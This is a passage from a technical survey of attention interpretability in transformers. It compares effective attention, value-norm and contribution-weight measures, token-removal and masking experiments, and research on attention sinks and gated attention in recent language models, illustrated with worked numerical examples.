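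They saw effective attention as a similar proposal with two limitations. It equals raw attention on short inputs, whereas norms differ from raw attention at any length. It also captures only a "binary effect", either cancelling a weight or keeping it. The second objection is too strong, because the projection often removes part of a weight. But effective attention does ignore how strongly the surviving directions affect the output. Suppose two tokens have the value vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights 0.9 and 0.1. There is no null space, so effective attention equals the raw weights. The norms of the weighted value vectors are 0.009 and 0.1, which correctly reflect that the first token adds almost nothing.

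### Contribution weights

Norms don't include direction, so they can't show that two long vectors cancel. If three tokens have the values 10, −10 and 1 and the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their weighted values are 4, −4 and 0.2. The first two cancel, so the output comes entirely from the third token, but its norm is 0.2, while theirs are 4 each.

To include direction, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much of each weighted vector points along the output o:

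$$c_j = \frac{\langle o,\ a_j t_j\rangle}{\lVert o\rVert^2} = a_j \cdot \frac{\lVert t_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\cdot \cos(o, t_j)$$

The last form has three factors: the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. The weighted vectors add up to o, so the contribution weights add up to 1. A negative contribution weight means that the token's weighted vector has a component opposite to the output. In the example, the contribution weights are 20, −20 and 1. The first two cancel, but their size also shows that contribution weights can become very large when the output is small.

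For a whole layer, o becomes the sum of all the heads' outputs. The contribution weights then add up to one over all heads and tokens together, so they also measure how much each head contributes.

The formula ignores the part of each vector at right angles to the output. Suppose two tokens have the values (1, 5) and (1, −5) and a weight of 0.5 each. The output is (1, 0), and each token contributes half. Setting the first value to zero would change the output to (0.5, −2.5), a much larger change than halving it. Contribution weights are the weight-times-gradient scores from earlier, for a loss that measures the output along its current direction. Later layers may respond more to some other direction.

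### Equivalent weights get different scores

In the earlier example of two tokens with identical values, the values are 1, 1 and 0, and two rows of weights give the output 0.95:

| Measure | Weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Weights (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective attention | (0.475, 0.475, 0) | (0.475, 0.475, 0) |
| Norm | (0.9, 0.05, 0) | (0.05, 0.9, 0) |
| Contribution weight | (0.947, 0.053, 0) | (0.053, 0.947, 0) |

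Norms and contribution weights preserve information about which copy the head attended to, which the projection loses. They are therefore not identifiable in Brunner and colleagues' sense, because the output and the value vectors don't determine them. In the three-token example, the attention weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) give token 3 the largest contribution, 0.55, while the equivalent weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) give token 2 the largest, 0.64. An analyst who wants to know how this head built its output can accept that, because the head computed only one of these sets of weights.

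Like effective attention, both measures change if we add the same constant to every value. In the three-token example, adding 1 changes the norms for attention weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) from (0, 0.5, 0.6) to (0.2, 1.0, 0.9), so token 2 overtakes token 3. The contribution weights change order in the same way. This affects the BERT results because Kobayashi and colleagues include the value layers' constant vector in every token's score.

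### Removing the highest-ranked tokens

An algebraic projection can't show whether a head's output affects the prediction, since later layers may not use it or another head may supply the same information. A removal test runs the model again without a token and measures the change in the prediction, so it includes the effects of all later computation. The result can also show that a ranking of tokens by importance is wrong.

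Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran such a test on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each head, they scored a token by averaging a measure over all the positions that could attend to it. They set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero at every layer and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as next-token prediction gets worse. If a measure identifies the tokens that matter, removing its highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing its lowest-scoring tokens should raise it only a little.

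They used texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared four measures:

- the raw attention weight
- the weight times the length of the value vector
- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute value of the contribution weight

Contribution weights did best at every removal rate in all four models, and raw attention did worst. Adding the direction of the value vectors improved the results most, and dividing by the length of the layer's output helped a little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the division helps by accounting for each head's influence on the layer, but the divisor is the same for every head, so it only changes how much each reading token counts in the average.

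With LLaMA-3.1-8B, they also removed low-ranked tokens on question-answering and language tasks, including MMLU, BoolQ and Winogrande. Accuracy stayed near its starting level up to higher removal rates when they ranked tokens by contribution weights than when they used the other measures. They present all these comparisons as curves and give no figures for the gaps, so the direction of the results is clearer than their size.

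The baselines did not include effective attention. These models have 128-dimensional values, so effective attention would normally equal raw attention for a reading token in the first 128 positions and could differ only at later positions.

The main experiment also protected attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first, that receive large weights but add little to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone kept every token whose vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the start-of-text token's. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the highest raw attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline.

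Removing important tokens is supposed to do the most damage, so raw attention does better than contribution weights by this test's criterion. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count the collapse against raw attention because they consider sinks meaningless. But in another experiment, they shrank the first token's value vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and perplexity rose steadily as the vector approached zero, so the first token does affect the predictions. The evidence for contribution weights therefore concerns how well they rank the other tokens.

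Because of the averaging, the test also shows only whether a measure ranks tokens well over a whole text, not whether a single heatmap entry is right. The ranking of the measures depended on how the removal threshold was set. With one threshold for the whole model instead of one per layer, results became more erratic for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and contribution weights stayed ahead in most conditions but not all.

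A second removal test found less benefit from the value vectors. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, tested nine language models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. For every reading token in every head, they kept only the N highest-scoring tokens and looked for the smallest N that kept the prediction loss close to normal. Choosing tokens by attention weight, or by weight times value-vector length, did far better than choosing at random. But the two rankings needed similar numbers of tokens in most models, and only Llama-2-7B clearly did better with lengths included.

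The two studies are not directly comparable. Mudarisov and colleagues chose a separate set of tokens for each reading token and included sinks among the candidates, so selecting by raw attention would usually have kept the sinks. The results suggest that the lengths of value vectors matter more when the analyst has already excluded the sinks, though neither study tested this directly.

### Different ways to remove a token

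In the tests above, the discarded tokens add nothing to the head's output and the remaining weights stay as they were. Another common method is to mask the token, setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then divides the masked token's weight among the others in proportion to their own. If o is the output and v_j the token's value, the two methods change the output by

$$\text{zeroing: } -a_j v_j \qquad\qquad \text{masking: } \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

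Zeroing measures how far the weighted value is from zero, and masking depends on how far the value is from the output. For the three-token example with weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and output 1.1, they disagree about every token:

| | Token 1 (value 0) | Token 2 (value 1) | Token 3 (value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Norm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Change in output after zeroing | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
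| Change in output after masking | +0.275 | +0.1 | −0.386 |

Both measures give token 1 a score of zero, yet masking it raises the output by a quarter, because its attention weight moves to tokens with higher values. Masking token 2 barely changes the output, even though it supplied nearly half of it, because its value is close to the weighted average of the other two tokens' values.

One advantage of masking is that adding a constant to every value vector doesn't change its effect. Mudarisov and colleagues prove the same for removing any set of tokens and rescaling the remaining weights. In their experiments, rescaling could substantially reduce the number of tokens a model needed, so part of the damage from plain deletion came from the drop in total weight, not the missing tokens.

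The choice of method can also change the result in a trained model. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) tested a robot-control transformer on five simulated household tasks, 50 times each, and edited its start-of-text token in several ways. The unedited model succeeded in 107 of 250 attempts. Masking the token gave 116 successes, a difference that could be due to chance, and zeroing its value gave 140. Inserting the value from a different scene left the total at 107. Someone who tried only masking would have concluded that the token hardly mattered. However, in a second run, zeroing raised the success rate by only 6 percentage points instead of 13, and all these results come from a single trained model.

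Both methods also affect later layers, because changing one layer's output changes the vectors that enter the next layer, and therefore the queries, keys and weights there. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) masks earlier steps of a model's reasoning and rescales the remaining weights. It leaves out the effect on the keys and values of the steps in between, and states that this makes the result approximate.

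Two methods limit these side effects. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) zeroes one token's value vector in a single layer, leaves the queries and keys alone, and measures how much the layer's final output changes. This measurement includes the feed-forward block and the residual stream, which norms and projections leave out. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) also deals with later layers. It records all the attention weights in a normal run, then removes some heads in a second run and reuses the recorded weights, so the removal can affect later values but not later attention weights. In that study, fixing the weights gave results similar to removing the heads without fixing them.

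*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compared several measures with a removal test in BERT. The task was to choose between word forms such as *do* and *does*, where one other word in the sentence determines the answer. The reference was the drop in the probability of the correct form after replacing each word with an unknown-word token. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with this drop:

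| Measure, combined over all layers | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Zeroing one value vector per layer | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Norms correlate better with the reference scores than raw attention does, and raw attention does no better than chance. But even the best correlation is low. This may be partly because the reference scores come from replacing words in the input, which changes the queries and keys of the whole sentence. Zeroing values avoids this side effect. The procedure for combining layers may also have lost information.

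### Adding attention to see whether behaviour changes

If attention weights explain what a model does, increasing the weight on helpful tokens should improve its predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, using articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens. They suspected that these tokens act as anchors that help a model keep track of context across a clause.

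They added a constant of up to 2 to the scores of all function tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They then checked that the attention had moved, and reported an increase of 16 to 24% on function tokens.

This increase is relative to a small average and is not a share of all attention. At a distance of five tokens, the mean weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model. The check might also understate the shift. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so in a single row the function tokens would gain as little as 16 to 24% only if they already held about 80% of the weight. The starting average for OPT-1.3B also equals the paper's average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included tokens that received no boost.

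The predicted improvement mostly failed to appear:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of extra attention to function tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant improvement, at best +0.33 points |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | worse, by up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 points at a distance of 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40, about zero overall |

The points measure "degradation", but the paper's only formula for this term describes how attention declines with distance, so it is unclear exactly which behaviour changed. Dangal and Shakya also verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

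In a separate experiment, they found that inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words. They conclude that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. This fits how a head computes its output, since inserting a comma adds a value vector, whereas increasing a weight only amplifies an existing one. However, they inserted the random words at random positions, so the difference may partly reflect position.

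The null results are weaker evidence that attention weights don't matter in general. The boost was the same in every head, including heads that match verbs to their objects or look at the previous word, so any benefit in some heads could have come with harm in others. Dangal and Shakya also don't report how much the heads' outputs changed. GPT-2 has 64-dimensional values and the texts had up to 512 tokens, so much of the added attention may have fallen in the null space, where it could not affect the outputs. Or the outputs may have changed substantially, and the later layers made little use of the difference. Comparing AT before and after the boost would distinguish these two cases.

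## Attention sinks in recent language models

Attention sinks are now the most common case of large attention weights with little effect on the output. BERT's heads attended to the separator token in much the same way. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected attention sinks from removal in their tests.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured sinks in three sizes of Llama 3.1. The share of heads whose average weight on the start-of-text token exceeded 0.8 was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In the largest model, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to this token. Small models that they trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, and training on longer texts produced more.

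Tokens other than the first can also become sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in DeepSeek-14B that behave normally up to layer 22 and then turn into sinks, with value vectors as short as the first token's.

### Zero contribution, large effect

If a sink's value vector is exactly zero, all of the sink's weight lies in the null space, so effective attention gives the sink a weight of zero.

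The sink still influences the output, because the weights in a row must sum to one. Any weight on the sink is weight that the other tokens don't get. If the sink is token 1, the head's output is

$$o = (1-a_1)\sum_{j\ge 2}\frac{a_j}{1-a_1}\,v_j$$

The sum is the average that the head would compute if we masked the sink, and the factor in front scales that average down. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats this factor as an implicit gate. In terms of the scores s that go into the softmax, it equals

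$$1-a_1 = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\ge2}e^{s_j} - s_1\Big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sink's score is thus a bar that the other tokens' combined score has to clear before the head outputs much.

In the three-token example with weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the other two tokens alone would average 1.5, and the gate of 0.02 reduces this to the output of 0.03. The table shows the effect of lowering only token 1's score.

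| Change in token 1's score | Weight on token 1 | Output | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 | 0.03 | (0, 0.006, 0.012) |
| −2 | 0.87 | 0.20 | (0, 0.04, 0.08) |
| −4 | 0.47 | 0.79 | (0, 0.16, 0.32) |
| masked | 0 | 1.5 | (0, 0.3, 0.6) |

Token 1 has zero effective attention in every row, although we changed only its score. The other two effective weights grow fifty-fold but stay in the ratio 1 to 2, so a heatmap that scales its colours separately for each row would show four identical rows.

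A token's contribution is its weight times its value, which is zero for this sink. Its effect through normalisation is how far the output moves when its score changes:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o)$$

For the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the derivative of the output with respect to each token's score is −0.029 for token 1, 0.010 for token 2 and 0.020 for token 3. The output is most sensitive to the score of token 1, the sink, even though that token contributes nothing to the output directly, because its score affects how much weight the other tokens receive.

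Small effective weights aren't enough to show that a sink has shut off a head, because other attention patterns can give the same small output. For example, if three tokens have values 0, 1 and −1, the attention weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) both give an output of zero, and effective attention is zero everywhere for both. The first pattern has a sink at token 1, while the second puts all its weight on tokens 2 and 3.

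### Heads that switch on and off

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. In their example, the start-of-text token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a simplified version of this behaviour requires a sink. Each input has a start token, one token with a trigger mark, and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero.

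The theorem covers every single-layer softmax attention model, however it was trained. As the model's worst-case error goes to zero, its weight on the start token must approach one at every position except the trigger, for all but a vanishing share of inputs. If some of these positions left noticeable weight on the content tokens, the value matrix would have to map those tokens to almost nothing, because the output there must be almost zero whatever the content is. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the output must depend on those tokens.

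For models with several layers, the result guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at one position. Ran-Milo also constructs a head that solves the task exactly without putting any weight on the start token. The head replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, so its weights need not sum to one. Small trained models developed strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU, as predicted.

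The proof shows that normalisation can force a head to use a sink, but it covers only a task that requires an output of almost exactly zero and models without feed-forward blocks. In a real transformer, those blocks might cancel some of an unwanted output. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that dropping normalisation in larger models removes sinks but harms performance or training stability.

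### Zeroing a sink's value and removing its weight

Comparing the effects of zeroing a token's value and masking the token can test for a switch. If a sink's value is already close to zero, zeroing it changes almost nothing, but masking the sink can change the output a lot.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, ran both tests on pretrained vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens, and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. For sinks with very short value vectors, zeroing the value or replacing it with a sink's value from another image had little effect. Removing the attention to these sinks or giving them an ordinary value vector changed the patch vectors much more.

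Zeroing the values of other sinks in the same models changed the final vectors substantially, because these sinks add a similar vector to every token that attends to them. Fesser and colleagues call them broadcast sinks. On a heatmap of attention weights, they look like sinks with near-zero values. In DINOv2-Giant, a large image model, Fesser and colleagues found broadcast sinks mainly in the deeper layers, while sinks with near-zero values were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

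Barbero and colleagues removed the start token from the input of language models. In models of about 120 million parameters trained with it always in first position, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token formed sinks on whatever token came first and reached a normal loss of 2.70. These results show that a model can come to depend on a particular sink, but not whether the loss rose because the sink was missing or because the input was unlike any in training.

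### How GPT-2 gives the first token a high score

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) produces its attention sink. In each head, GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector to every query. The dot product of this vector with a token's key raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every query.

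The query constant gives the first token an unusually large boost in attention. The feed-forward block in the first layer turns the position vector of the first position into a vector with a few very large entries. In later layers, the key matrices map those entries to a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query constant.

Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of this circuit at a time and measured the average weight on the first position, using 300 texts of 40 tokens:

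| Change | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| none | 0.563 |
| set the query constants to zero | 0.251 |
| give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| zero the three key-matrix columns that read the largest entries | 0.367 |
| zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |
| erase the first token's own word vector | 0.561 |

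The sink depends on the position and hardly at all on the word, so the bright first column in a GPT-2 heatmap is not evidence that the first word matters to the text. In the gate formula, the query constant sets a high threshold s₁ that is partly the same for every reading token.

These experiments explain where the high score comes from, but they don't test what the heads use it for. The circuit is also specific to GPT-2, since many newer models form sinks without query constants or position vectors.

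### Giving the head a separate gate

If heads use sinks to switch off, a head that can switch off another way should no longer need a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the reading token's vector. They trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens each.

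| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| on the head's output, one number per entry | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| on the head's output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| on the output, but the same for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| on the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| on the output, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
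| on the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last five rows are the most informative. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that the head reads from, so it can't shut the head off for one reading token and leave it open for another. A gate that never goes below 0.5 can't shut the head off at all, and the sink stays almost as large as without a gate. The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that can close for a particular reading token. The sink's weight has the same effect through normalisation. Every gate improved perplexity, including those that left the sinks in place, so the improvement doesn't come only from removing sinks.

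Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, note that Qwen3-Next, a later production model, adopted this gate. In a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, they found that the gate kept less than 5% of the squared size of the output patterns they examined. The heads are apparently still almost off much of the time, but there is no attention sink to indicate this.

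In a gated model, a head can have a sharp attention pattern and still add almost nothing, so analysts have to read the gate's values alongside the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead add a constant to the softmax denominator, which is mathematically the same as adding a permanent extra token with a value of zero. That token's weight is one minus the sum of the row's other weights.

Gates don't remove every kind of sink. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with the same type of gate, the number of near-zero sinks they detected per image fell from 0.25 to 0.00, but the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate can only scale a head's output, so it can't replace a token that supplies a shared vector.

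### How close sink values are to zero

The calculations so far have assumed that the sink's value vector is exactly zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured the lengths of value vectors in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The first token's value vector was typically 5 to 30% as long as the median value vector in the same head. Its cosine similarity with other tokens' value vectors was slightly negative, about −0.1 to −0.2.

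Sink weight in these models is therefore not in the exact null space. A short value vector can also affect the output when its weight is large. With a weight of 0.8, the sink adds a vector 0.04 to 0.24 times as long as a typical value vector. The other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.2, so together they add at most about 0.2 on the same scale, even if their values all point the same way.

Mudarisov and colleagues' classification of heads fits this calculation. At each position, they looked for the token with the largest product of attention weight and value length. This was most often the first token in 60% of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B and 51% of those of Gemma-7B. In most heads of the other three models, no token regularly had the largest product.

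A head can also be quiet without a sink value of zero. Fesser and colleagues prove that if a sink has a weight of at least 1 − ε and the head's output is no longer than δ, the length of the sink's value is at most

$$\frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where V_max is the length of the longest value vector. An exact zero is necessary only when the sink has all the weight and the output is exactly zero. With a weight of 0.8 and an output 5% as long as the longest value, the sink's value could be up to 31% as long, provided that the other tokens cancel most of it.

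The negative cosines help with this cancellation, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress the drift caused by many small weights. Their model predicts the shortest output when the sink's weight is somewhat below one. But the gain from opposite directions looks small. If the sink's value is 20% as long as the others and its cosine with them is −0.2, their formula gives a minimum output length of 0.185 at a sink weight of 0.93, compared with 0.20 when the sink has all the weight. They also found that shrinking the sink's value towards zero made Llama-3.1-8B's predictions steadily worse, which is stronger evidence that the value matters.

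How much of a sink's weight effective attention removes depends on both the length and the direction of the sink's value. Suppose the weights are again (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), but the sink's value has length 0.1. If the three values are 0.1, 1 and 2, the sink's effective weight is 0.003. If they are (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), the sink keeps its full weight of 0.98 because its value is orthogonal to the others. Pairwise cosines aren't enough to determine which case is closer to real heads, because a value can have a small cosine with each of the others and still be close to a linear combination of them.

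Suppose a text has 1,024 tokens with 128-dimensional values, the other tokens' values cover all directions evenly, and the sink's value is 20% as long as theirs. The projection would then leave about 0.5% of the sink's weight on the sink. If the other values covered the sink's direction only a hundredth as strongly, about a third would remain. No study seems to have applied effective attention to a recent language model with sinks, so it is unknown where real heads fall between these figures.
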